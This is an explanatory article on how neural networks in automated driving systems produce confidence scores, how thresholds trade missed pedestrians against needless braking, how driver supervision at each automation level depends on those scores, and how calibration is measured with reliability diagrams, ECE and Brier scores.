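# Neural network confidence scores in driving systems

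## How a driving system sees, decides and shares control

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network attaches to one of its outputs. A neural network is a program that learns from example data by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers. In a car, the network might take a camera image and output "pedestrian, at this position, 0.83". Later software turns this score into a decision, usually by comparing it with a threshold. The car treats the pedestrian as real only if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise drives as if nobody were there.

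Anyone who builds, regulates or drives a car that uses confidence scores needs to know what a score means, what the car should do with it, and what the manufacturer should tell drivers about it. They can't learn any of this from the word "confidence" alone. A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance of being right only if measurements show that outputs with that score are right about 83% of the time.

### From sensors to steering

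Most driving software is still modular, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). A modular system is a chain of separate programs, each of which does one job and passes its results to the next. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path or control command. Papers divide the modular chain in different places. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, counts four modules (sensing, perception, planning and control), while *Moving Forward* (2024) counts five stages after the sensors, with localization and prediction as separate stages. The work is much the same under either scheme, and it's easiest to follow through a single cycle. Suppose a car is travelling down a town street at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van.

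A driving system first senses its surroundings with cameras, which record images many times a second. Many systems add radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors produce raw data, such as the brightness and colour of pixels from a camera or a cloud of points in space from a lidar, and don't identify objects such as pedestrians.

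Perception turns those measurements into a description of the scene. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, divide this work into finding where the car is and finding what is around it. Networks do the second task in several ways. A classifier assigns a category to a whole image or to one object cropped from it. A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel, so that road, pavement and sky each get their own region. A detector, which matters most for the pedestrian by the van, finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class and a score. The software then merges the results from the different sensors into a model of the surroundings, which according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* may include maps of free and occupied space.

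A detector that works on one image at a time keeps no record of earlier images, so a tracker maintains a running record of each object, called a track. On every new frame, the tracker estimates each object's current position from its past motion and matches the new boxes to the existing tracks. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023) lists these steps as kinematic prediction and data association. If a pedestrian appears for half a second and then disappears behind a parked van, the detector can no longer detect them, but the tracker can keep estimating their position for a while.

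Next, the prediction stage forecasts where each tracked object will go. The pedestrian may wait at the kerb or cross, and a predictor can output both paths with a weight on each. These weights represent uncertainty about what the person will do, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about whether there is a person at all. A predictor might put equal weight on waiting and crossing without any information that the "pedestrian" came from a detection with a score of 0.55.

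The planner then chooses a path and a speed. In a common scheme, it adds up penalties for each candidate, such as those for passing close to a person, braking harshly or losing time, and searches for the candidate with the lowest total. According to the same 2023 review, planners in modular systems mostly rely on elaborate hand-written rules, which often fail to cover the situations that arise on real roads. The control stage converts the chosen path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. By then the next image has arrived, and the cycle begins again.

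The boundaries between these stages are partly a matter of convenience. The survey *To New Beginnings* notes that Autoware and Apollo, two widely used software platforms for automated driving, keep detection, tracking and prediction separate, but it also catalogues networks that merge two or all three. When the stages are separate, each stage can use only the output of the one before it.

### Where a score becomes a yes or no

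The perception stage produces confidence scores and usually filters detections by score before passing them on. A detector normally outputs far more boxes than there are objects in the scene. For the street with the van, it might output a van at 0.97, a pedestrian at 0.62, and a second box labelled as a pedestrian at 0.08 that is actually a reflection in a shop window. To keep the planner from swerving around reflections, the software discards every box that scores below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, only the van and the first pedestrian go on to the tracker.

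The result is a hard decision, either a yes or no or a single label, which replaces the numerical score. If the detector passes on only boxes and labels, no later stage can distinguish a pedestrian scored at 0.62 from one scored at 0.97. Some designs also pass on the score so later stages can use it. Even then, the system eventually has to make a hard decision, because in each cycle the car either brakes or does not.

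Reducing a classifier's scores to a single label also loses information. Suppose a classifier gives one object 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.15 for everything else. If the system keeps only the highest-scoring class, it labels the object "pedestrian" and discards the near tie. The near tie would be useful for predicting the object's motion, because a cyclist may be moving three or four times as fast as a pedestrian.

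Confidence scores also serve as a check on perception itself. Yatbaz and colleagues review methods for detecting a network's errors while the car is driving, including a family of methods that monitor confidence values and raise an alert when they cross a threshold. They warn that the raw values may not be realistic, so a good deal of the research on this family involves improving the values before applying a threshold.

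### Missed pedestrians and needless braking

Wherever the threshold is set, the system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a detection of something that isn't there. For example, the car might brake hard for a reflection in a shop window, and the driver behind may run into it. A false negative is a failure to detect something that is there, as when a pedestrian steps into the road and the car does not slow down.

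Yatbaz and colleagues open their review with two fatal failures of perception. In 2018, an automated Uber vehicle failed to correctly detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle, and the pedestrian died. In the other case, Tesla's Autopilot momentarily failed to detect lane markings while running in an SUV, and the crash killed the car's owner. Neither case shows that a confidence threshold was set wrongly, because a network can give a real object a score so close to zero that no usable threshold would keep the detection.

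For objects with middling scores, though, the threshold determines which error the car makes. In an invented example, a car meets 1,000 things that might be a pedestrian in its path. Of these, 100 are pedestrians and 900 are shadows, signs, puffs of steam and the like. The car brakes whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed (of 100) | Needless braking (of 900) |
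|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 saves four pedestrians and adds 63 needless stops. Raising it to 0.8 nearly gets rid of the needless stops and misses 15 more people. The reason is that the scores of the two groups overlap. Some real pedestrians, distant or half hidden, score 0.4, and so do some shadows. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, the two error rates are

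false negative rate = P(*s* ≤ *t*, given a pedestrian)

false positive rate = P(*s* > *t*, given no pedestrian)

where P stands for probability. As *t* rises, the first rate can only grow or stay the same, and the second can only shrink or stay the same. So moving the threshold can't reduce both. To do that, an engineer has to pull the two groups of scores further apart, with a better network, another sensor, or more frames of the same object. More frames take time, and at 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second.

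A low false positive rate can also lead to frequent needless braking. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 3%, and 94 of the 121 brakings are for real people. But real roads have far more shadows than pedestrians in the car's path. If both rates stayed the same and the car met 99,900 harmless things for every 100 pedestrians, it would brake correctly 94 times and needlessly about 3,000 times. Nobody would put up with such a car for long. This is a strong reason to set a high threshold in any system that brakes by itself, but a high threshold also makes the system miss more pedestrians.

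### Who must notice that the system is failing

Whether a missed object leads to a collision depends partly on who else is watching the road. The standard classification, from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels apply to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. They don't cover automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. The main difference here between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who has to notice when the system is failing.

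At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes this as driver support that the driver must continually supervise, intervening when needed. The short description does not mention an alert.

At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, such as heavy motorway traffic, and a person has to take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. Because the person need not watch the road, the system has to detect that it is reaching its limits and issue a takeover request, the signal to resume control. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, points out that a mechanical failure outside the automation may come without a request. Someone absorbed in a film might not notice such a failure.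 If the person doesn't respond, the car may resort to a cruder fallback. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of stopping in the lane.

At Level 4, the system must notice a problem and respond without help from passengers, by bringing the car to a state of minimal risk, such as a stop in a safe place. The system has to do this only within the conditions it is built for, such as a mapped district of one city.

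According to Yatbaz and colleagues, an alert from a perception monitor can trigger a handover to the human at Level 3 and a minimum-risk manoeuvre at Level 4. In both cases, safety depends on the software's ability to detect its own errors. If a Level 3 system misses an object and detects no problem, it sends no takeover request.

Level 2 relies on the driver instead. A set of slides from SAE International gives the Level 2 driver's role as "Object and Event Detection and Response", which is nearly all the mental work of driving, since it covers spotting things, recognising what they are and being ready to act. The slides give the Level 3 driver's role as detecting and responding to the automation's alerts. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, tells users of Level 2 features that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals. In the table of roles reproduced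 in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 2 driver also decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on and off. SAE's levels describe what each party is supposed to do, so a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road still has the driver's role.

The supervising driver can see the road, often better than the cameras can, but can't see the confidence scores. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5. The car may brake just as smoothly for a pedestrian scored at 0.52 as for one scored at 0.98, so the driver can't tell that the system nearly missed the first. The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian scored at 0.48, but the driver sees that pedestrian plainly and expects the car to slow as it did the last fifty times. The driver discovers the problem only when the car fails to slow.

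A driver who waits for the car to respond may have little room left to stop. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The driver gives the car one second to respond, then needs another second and a half to realise that it won't and to reach the brake. In that time the car covers about 35 metres, and a hard stop takes roughly another 14. A driver who began reacting at first sight, with the same second and a half to reach the brake, would stop about five metres short of the pedestrian.

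Experience with the system probably makes this worse. People are generally poor at supervising automation, and *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* repeats an old finding that they get worse at it as the automation improves. Drivers come to expect the car to work correctly, so they are slower to notice when it doesn't, and they may be out of practice when they take over. If that is right, a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten thousand could leave its driver less ready for a miss than a detector that misses one in fifty, though the driver would also need to intervene far less often.

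The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sums up Level 2 automation for consumers as "You drive, you monitor". It classes Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software as partial automation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about the software, concerns nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. According to the letter, the circumstances indicate that the drivers may not have known that the system was less able to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

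## How a network produces a score instead of a yes or no

A confidence score starts out as a number with no upper or lower limit. For each class, the last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature that the earlier layers found in the image by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the class's logit, which might be −4 or 11. A higher logit means the image has more of the features that went with that class in the training data. A fixed formula then converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1.

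### From logits to scores

When a question has only two answers, such as whether a patch of road contains a pedestrian, one logit *z* is enough. The formula is the sigmoid function:

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here exp(*x*) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The curve flattens at both ends, so increasing the logit from 4 to 6 only raises the score from 0.982 to 0.998. Each extra unit of logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by e. A pedestrian scored at 0.83 has a logit of about 1.6, or odds of nearly five to one.

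With more than two classes, the usual formula is softmax. For class *i* out of *K* classes,

*s*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

The name "softmax" comes from Bridle's 1990 paper on speech recognition, *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. Bridle wanted outputs that could serve as a probability distribution over the classes, so they had to be positive and add up to 1. A separate sigmoid for each class makes the outputs positive but doesn't ensure that they add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each number, which makes it positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results add up to 1. The order of the classes doesn't change, and Bridle described the function as a smooth version of picking the largest value.

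Suppose a car's headlights pick out a dark shape on the road at night, and a classifier with three classes computes these logits:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.35 |
| Cyclist | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.19 |
| Debris | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.47 |

A system that keeps only the class with the highest score will label the shape "debris". But the three classes exclude one another, so we can add the scores for pedestrian and cyclist, which total 0.53 before rounding. If the scores are good probabilities, the shape is more likely than not a person on foot or on a bicycle. Debris has the highest score only because two classes split the score for a person. If the engineers had used a single "person" class, and it had received the combined score, the system would have labeled the shape "person" on the same evidence.

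Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit in the example were 10 lower, at −8.8, −9.4 and −8.5, the scores would be the same, even though such low logits might mean that the shape hardly resembles any of the three classes. Softmax scores also always add up to 1. If the shape is a deer lying in the road and the classifier has no class for deer, the scores for pedestrian, cyclist and debris still add up to 1. An extra class called "other" helps only if the network learns to put deer in it. Some networks instead use a separate sigmoid for each class, so every score can be low at once, though low scores for an unfamiliar object aren't guaranteed.

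Multiplying the logits, unlike shifting them, changes the scores. Doubling all three gives 0.32 for pedestrian, 0.10 for cyclist and 0.58 for debris. The label is still "debris", but the combined chance of a pedestrian or cyclist drops from 0.53 to 0.42. Both sets of logits get the same result on a test that only counts correct labels, so such a test can't show which scores are closer to the truth.

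### Why training can produce probabilities

The reason to expect a network's scores to come close to real probabilities is the way it learns, since numbers can be positive and add up to 1 without being the probabilities of anything. Its training images have hard labels, meaning that each shape is labeled as a pedestrian or not, never as "70% pedestrian". The training program computes a penalty for the network's outputs, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The most common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the score the network gave the correct class. A score of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

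Suppose the training data includes many dark shapes that the network can't tell apart, and 70% of them are pedestrians. The network has to give them all the same pedestrian score, *q*, so its average cross-entropy on these shapes is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). The table compares cross-entropy with two other losses, the squared and absolute differences between the score and the label, which is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else.

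| Score *q* | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest at 0.70, the true proportion. Absolute error keeps falling all the way to a score of 1, so it would train the network to turn 70% into certainty. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is lowest when the score equals the true probability. It is strictly proper if no other score does as well. For squared error the algebra is short. If the true probability is *p*, the average loss is

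*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the score, so training can only reduce (*q* − *p*)², which reaches zero when *q* = *p*.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved that the best possible outputs under squared error or cross-entropy are class probabilities, for any number of classes. For each input, the best output for a class is the average label among all cases with that input. Each label is 0 or 1, so this average is the probability of the class. They also tested the result on artificial problems with known probabilities. With 4,000 training examples per class, the networks' outputs closely followed the true curves wherever examples were common. The outputs there also added up to roughly 1, although the networks had no softmax to guarantee it.

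Richard and Lippmann pointed out that an output well away from 0 and 1 may mean that the classes overlap, though engineers at the time often took it as a sign that the network needed more training. This still applies to driving. If pedestrians in dark coats and piles of bin bags really do look alike at night, 0.6 may be the best score any network could give an image of one of them.

Cross-entropy also works well with softmax because, as Bridle pointed out, training then adjusts each logit in proportion to the score minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the dark shape was a pedestrian, the differences are −0.65 for pedestrian, 0.19 for cyclist and 0.47 for debris. Training raises the pedestrian logit and lowers the other two, debris more than cyclist. The adjustments average to zero when the scores match the frequencies of the labels.

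### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume unlimited training examples and a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can happen without that flexibility. Inputs from one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs from the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the inputs, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so its scores are wrong over much of the range even though it minimises a proper loss.

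In modern image networks, too little training data is usually a bigger worry than too little flexibility. Richard and Lippmann's estimates got worse as they reduced the number of examples per class from 4,000 to 3,000 and then to 1,000. The estimates were worst for inputs that were rare in training, because errors on those inputs added little to the total loss. A driving network has the same weakness with things that rarely appear in its training data.

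A flexible network with limited data can also overfit, learning the details of its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that cross-entropy can be written directly in terms of the logit. For an image that shows a pedestrian, it is ln(1 + exp(−*z*)). This is 0.049 at a logit of 3 and 0.0025 at a logit of 6, and it keeps falling as the logit grows. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to move all its logits further from zero. Its scores then approach 0 and 1, which suits the training images, but the network still makes mistakes on new images, now with scores near 1. Błasiok and colleagues use the gap between training loss and loss on new data to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small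 datasets exactly, had unreliable scores, while networks trained on huge datasets often do better.

The scores also depend on the mix of classes in the training data. Suppose half the night-time shapes in the training set were debris, because engineers had deliberately collected more of it, and a quarter each were pedestrians and cyclists. On the roads where the car drives, half are pedestrians and a quarter each are cyclists and debris. Richard and Lippmann show how to correct for this without retraining, by dividing each score by the class's share of the training data, multiplying by its share on the road, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For the dark shape, this turns 0.35, 0.19 and 0.47 into 0.62 for pedestrian, 0.17 for cyclist and 0.21 for debris, so the label changes to "pedestrian". The correction assumes that each class looks the same on the road as in training,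 and that somebody knows the mix on the road, which may differ between a city centre at closing time and a motorway at dawn. Richard and Lippmann also warn against the common practice of training on extra examples of whatever the network confuses most, because this distorts the estimates.

Engineers sometimes choose a loss that isn't proper. Detectors are trained on far more background than objects, and focal loss is a popular way to correct for this imbalance. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the score of the correct class and γ (gamma) is a setting above zero, so that easy examples count for less. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the best possible network under focal loss still ranks the classes in the right order, but its scores aren't the true probabilities.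 When its top score is between 0.5 and 1, that score is too low. With two classes and γ = 2, their equations imply that a score of 0.70 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.91. They also give a formula that recovers the true probability from the score. If a real network is overconfident for other reasons, the two errors can partly cancel.

### How a detector scores a box

A classifier labels one object, whereas a detector computes scores at thousands of positions in an image, most of which show only road, sky or buildings. At each position it outputs the edges of a box and a score for every class. Many detectors also output an objectness score, for whether there is any object at that position, and multiply it by the class score. Others, including the widely used YOLOv8, have a separate sigmoid for each class and use the highest result as the box's score.

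To decide whether a box is correct, researchers compare it with one a person drew around the real object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A common rule counts a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

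The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a smaller object. If a box is 4 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 0.82 for a pedestrian about 40 pixels wide. For a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide, the IoU is 0.33 and the box counts as wrong. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that the IoU rule fails for the tiny figures in infrared images from drones, though it treats the measure as stable for cameras on vehicles.

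Several neighbouring positions usually respond to the same pedestrian, so the raw output might contain five boxes around one person. A procedure called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. The procedure doesn't distinguish two boxes around one person from boxes around two people. If two people cross the road side by side and one partly hides the other, it may delete the box around one of them even if that box scored 0.9. Some versions also compare boxes of different classes. If a detector drew a "debris" box at 0.47 and a "pedestrian" box at 0.35 around the dark shape, such a version would keep only the debris box.

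*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that these clean-up steps also strongly influenced how well the remaining scores matched results. In one case, the scores for objects became too low and those for background too high.

A detector's score of 0.7 combines several doubts. In a design that multiplies objectness by class score, an objectness of 0.95 and a pedestrian score of 0.74 give 0.70, and so do an objectness of 0.74 and a pedestrian score of 0.95. In the first case, something is almost certainly in the road, but it may not be a pedestrian. In the second, there may be nothing there. A planner that receives only the 0.70 can't treat the two cases differently. Neither factor shows whether the box is in the right place, unless the designers also trained the score to reflect IoU.

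An object's size can also affect its score. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three detectors that search an image for whatever a text phrase describes. One of them, GroundingDINO, gave small objects an average score of 0.18 and large ones 0.52. "Small" here means an area below 32 × 32 pixels, which would include a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall. Finding half of the small objects required a threshold as low as 0.129, compared with 0.476 for the large ones. Scores also depended on the wording of the phrase. When the researchers replaced a specific phrase such as "a dog" with "an object", the average score for the same boxes fell from 0.40 to 0.19. They tested on everyday photographs, and their explanation relies on how these detectors compare images with text, so the figures don't carry over directly to an ordinary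 driving detector. But they show that the same threshold can be stricter for distant objects than for near ones.

Some of the detail the single score leaves out is still available inside the detector. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took 68 numbers for each box from YOLOv8x, a large version of YOLOv8. These included the scores for competing classes, the box's size and position, and its overlap with stronger boxes. They trained a second, much smaller model on these numbers to estimate the probability that the box was real. On new images from BDD100K, the public driving dataset they had trained it on, the estimates differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.11 percentage points. In images of fog from a different dataset, though, 17% of the boxes with an estimate near 9% were real.

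### Moving the final threshold

After duplicate removal, Taylor and colleagues still had 3.34 million boxes with scores of at least 0.001 from 21,831 frames of BDD100K, or about 150 per frame. Researchers describe the effect of the final threshold on such a list with two fractions:

precision = correct boxes kept / all boxes kept

recall = real objects found / all real objects

Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate. Precision replaces the false positive rate because nobody can count all the places in an image where a detector correctly reported nothing. Precision also depends on how rare pedestrians are. In the earlier braking example, with the threshold at 0.5, it drops from 78% to about 3% on the road with far more harmless things.

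Suppose an image contains five pedestrians, and the detector outputs seven pedestrian boxes. The boxes with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.62 and 0.33 are correct, those with scores of 0.74, 0.41 and 0.12 are wrong, and no box covers the fifth pedestrian.

| Threshold | Boxes kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
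| 0.3 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall. It usually reduces precision, but here precision rises when the threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.5 because the next box on the list is correct. Recall stops at 0.80 because the fifth pedestrian has no box. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no confidence score. Software that looks for low scores therefore can't flag a missed pedestrian.

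Published comparisons of detectors mostly avoid choosing a threshold by reporting average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold varies. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that anyone who deploys a detector has to fix one threshold, so they can't tell from a high average how many pedestrians their car will miss. Average precision also depends on the IoU required for a box to count as correct. In Taylor and colleagues' test on everyday photographs, YOLOv8x scored 69.8% at a required IoU of 0.5 and 58.0% at 0.75.

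Taylor and colleagues measured how well a fixed threshold works when conditions change. They aimed to miss no more than 20% of the objects in an average image. A threshold chosen on clear days missed between 28% and 36% at night. Lowering the threshold for night images brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 false objects per image. Bad weather by day had a smaller effect. A single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog, and separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand met the target with 1.6 to 6.2 false objects per image. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, so no threshold could recover them.

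These figures probably overstate the problem for a production car. The detector had learned from everyday photographs, and Taylor and colleagues deliberately didn't retrain it for driving. They also judged each image separately, without a tracker to filter out objects that appear for a single frame. But the night result shows how little a threshold can achieve by itself. Meeting the target for missed objects meant 117 false objects per image, which would make the output almost useless for braking. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on how serious each kind of error is.

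### Uncertainty about position and distance

A box can count as correct and still put a pedestrian at the wrong distance. Some systems estimate distance from a single camera by finding where the bottom of the box meets the road. With a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 17 metres away might have a box 100 pixels tall. If the detector places the whole box 25 pixels too high, the IoU is 0.6, which passes the usual test, but the estimated distance is about 24 metres.

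A network can output an estimate of this kind of error too. Instead of a single distance, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describes how far the true distance is likely to be from the mean. The square of σ is the variance. If the true distance is *y*, a common training loss is

(*y* − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

A larger σ reduces the loss from a bad estimate by shrinking the first term, but it also increases the second term. Among objects that the network can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. The network can therefore learn to output a larger σ for distant or blurred objects without any uncertainty labels in the training images. The same method works for the positions of a box's edges. YOLOv8 uses a related method that spreads scores over several possible positions for each edge, so a wide spread indicates an uncertain edge.

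Suppose the network estimates a pedestrian's distance with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the pedestrian is between 34 and 46 metres away about 95% of the time. The detector might still give the same pedestrian a score of 0.98, because a person can be easy to recognise even when their distance is hard to estimate. But the network learns to produce the standard deviation from training, just as it does the score, so limited data and overfitting can make either one wrong.

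## Whether the score matches how often the network is right

To find out how far limited data and overfitting have distorted a network's scores, engineers run the network on labelled images that it didn't train on and count how often outputs with a given score are correct. If about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those scored 0.6, and so on over the whole range, the network is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

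P(label correct, given score *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

The probability here refers to a whole collection of images, so a network can be calibrated on one collection, such as images of sunny suburban streets, and poorly calibrated on another. Nobody can check a single score of 0.83, because the pedestrian is either there or not.

Software can use calibrated scores to estimate how many of its boxes are false without anyone having to label the image. Taylor and colleagues do this by adding 1 − *p* for every box they keep, where *p* is the probability that the box is real. In the street with the parked van, the boxes at 0.97 and 0.62 would give 0.03 + 0.38, or 0.41 expected false boxes. If the network is overconfident, this estimate is too low.

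The definition above covers only the class with the highest score, so for the dark shape on the road at night, it applies to the 0.47 for debris but not the 0.35 for pedestrian. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) also give a stricter definition in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, in which every class's score has to match that class's frequency, but they use the weaker one because it is more practical. A planner that has to avoid pedestrians needs the 0.35 to be right too, and a good published figure for the top class doesn't guarantee that.

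### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a graph. Engineers divide the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the fraction of correct outputs in each bin against the average score. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the network is overconfident, because the fraction of correct outputs is lower than the average score, and points above it mean the network is underconfident. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many outputs are in each bin, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may involve three detections or 3,000.

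Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |fraction correct − average score|

If a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.9 and 75 of them are right, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.15. If it gives another 100 a score of 0.6 and 55 are right, the gap is 0.05. Each group is half of the total, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps weighted by group size, is 0.10. The largest gap, 0.15, is the maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses.

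The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 75 of the detections scored 0.6 had been right as well, the detector would be overconfident by 0.15 in one group and underconfident by 0.15 in the other. With a bin for each group, the ECE is 0.15. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average score and the fraction correct are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins make the ECE too high. In a bin of only ten detections scored 0.8, a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance, and these gaps can't cancel across bins because the ECE ignores their sign. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images and checked that their results held for other versions of the measure.

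Errors can cancel out in the ECE however the scores are binned. Suppose a detector gives both near and distant pedestrians a score of 0.8, and is correct for 95% of the near ones and 65% of an equal number of distant ones. Its ECE is zero because its average accuracy is 80%. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduces the detection ECE, or D-ECE, which bins detections by the horizontal position, vertical position, width and height of their boxes as well as by score. Five bins for each of these five quantities make 3,125 combinations, so the test needs a great many detections.

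The average can also hide a large error in a rare class. If scores are off by 0.01 for 9,900 cars and by 0.40 for 100 cyclists, the weighted average gap is only 0.014, which would probably satisfy an engineer who saw no other figure.

### Why calibrated scores can still be useless

In the worked example, 130 of the 200 detections (65%) were right. A program that gave every detection a score of 0.65 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its scores couldn't be used to separate right detections from wrong ones, because any threshold would either keep all 200 or discard them all.

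The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, penalises a mismatch between the network's confidence scores and how often it is right. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.10 | 0.230 |
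| 0.65 for all (base rate) | 0 | 0.228 |
| 0.75 and 0.55 (repaired) | 0 | 0.218 |

The original scores separate the better detections from the worse ones, but they do slightly worse than the constant because their overconfidence raises the Brier score more than the separation lowers it. The repaired scores keep the separation and remove the overconfidence, so they do best. A poor Brier score doesn't show whether a network is miscalibrated or can't distinguish the cases, which is a reason to look at ECE as well.

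### From calibrated to overconfident, and partly back

A 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on questions with two answers. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The 5-layer network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy.

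Guo and colleagues then varied the design and found that deeper and wider networks had higher ECEs, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. They didn't claim to have proved the cause, but one of their training runs fits the explanation that logits keep growing after a network has learned its training images. Late in that run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images got worse, so an engineer who picks the most accurate version of such a network will get an overconfident one.

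In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the most accurate recent ones were also well calibrated. The best were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, the small filters that older image networks slide across a picture. Within most families, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, but they were better calibrated on altered or unusual ones.

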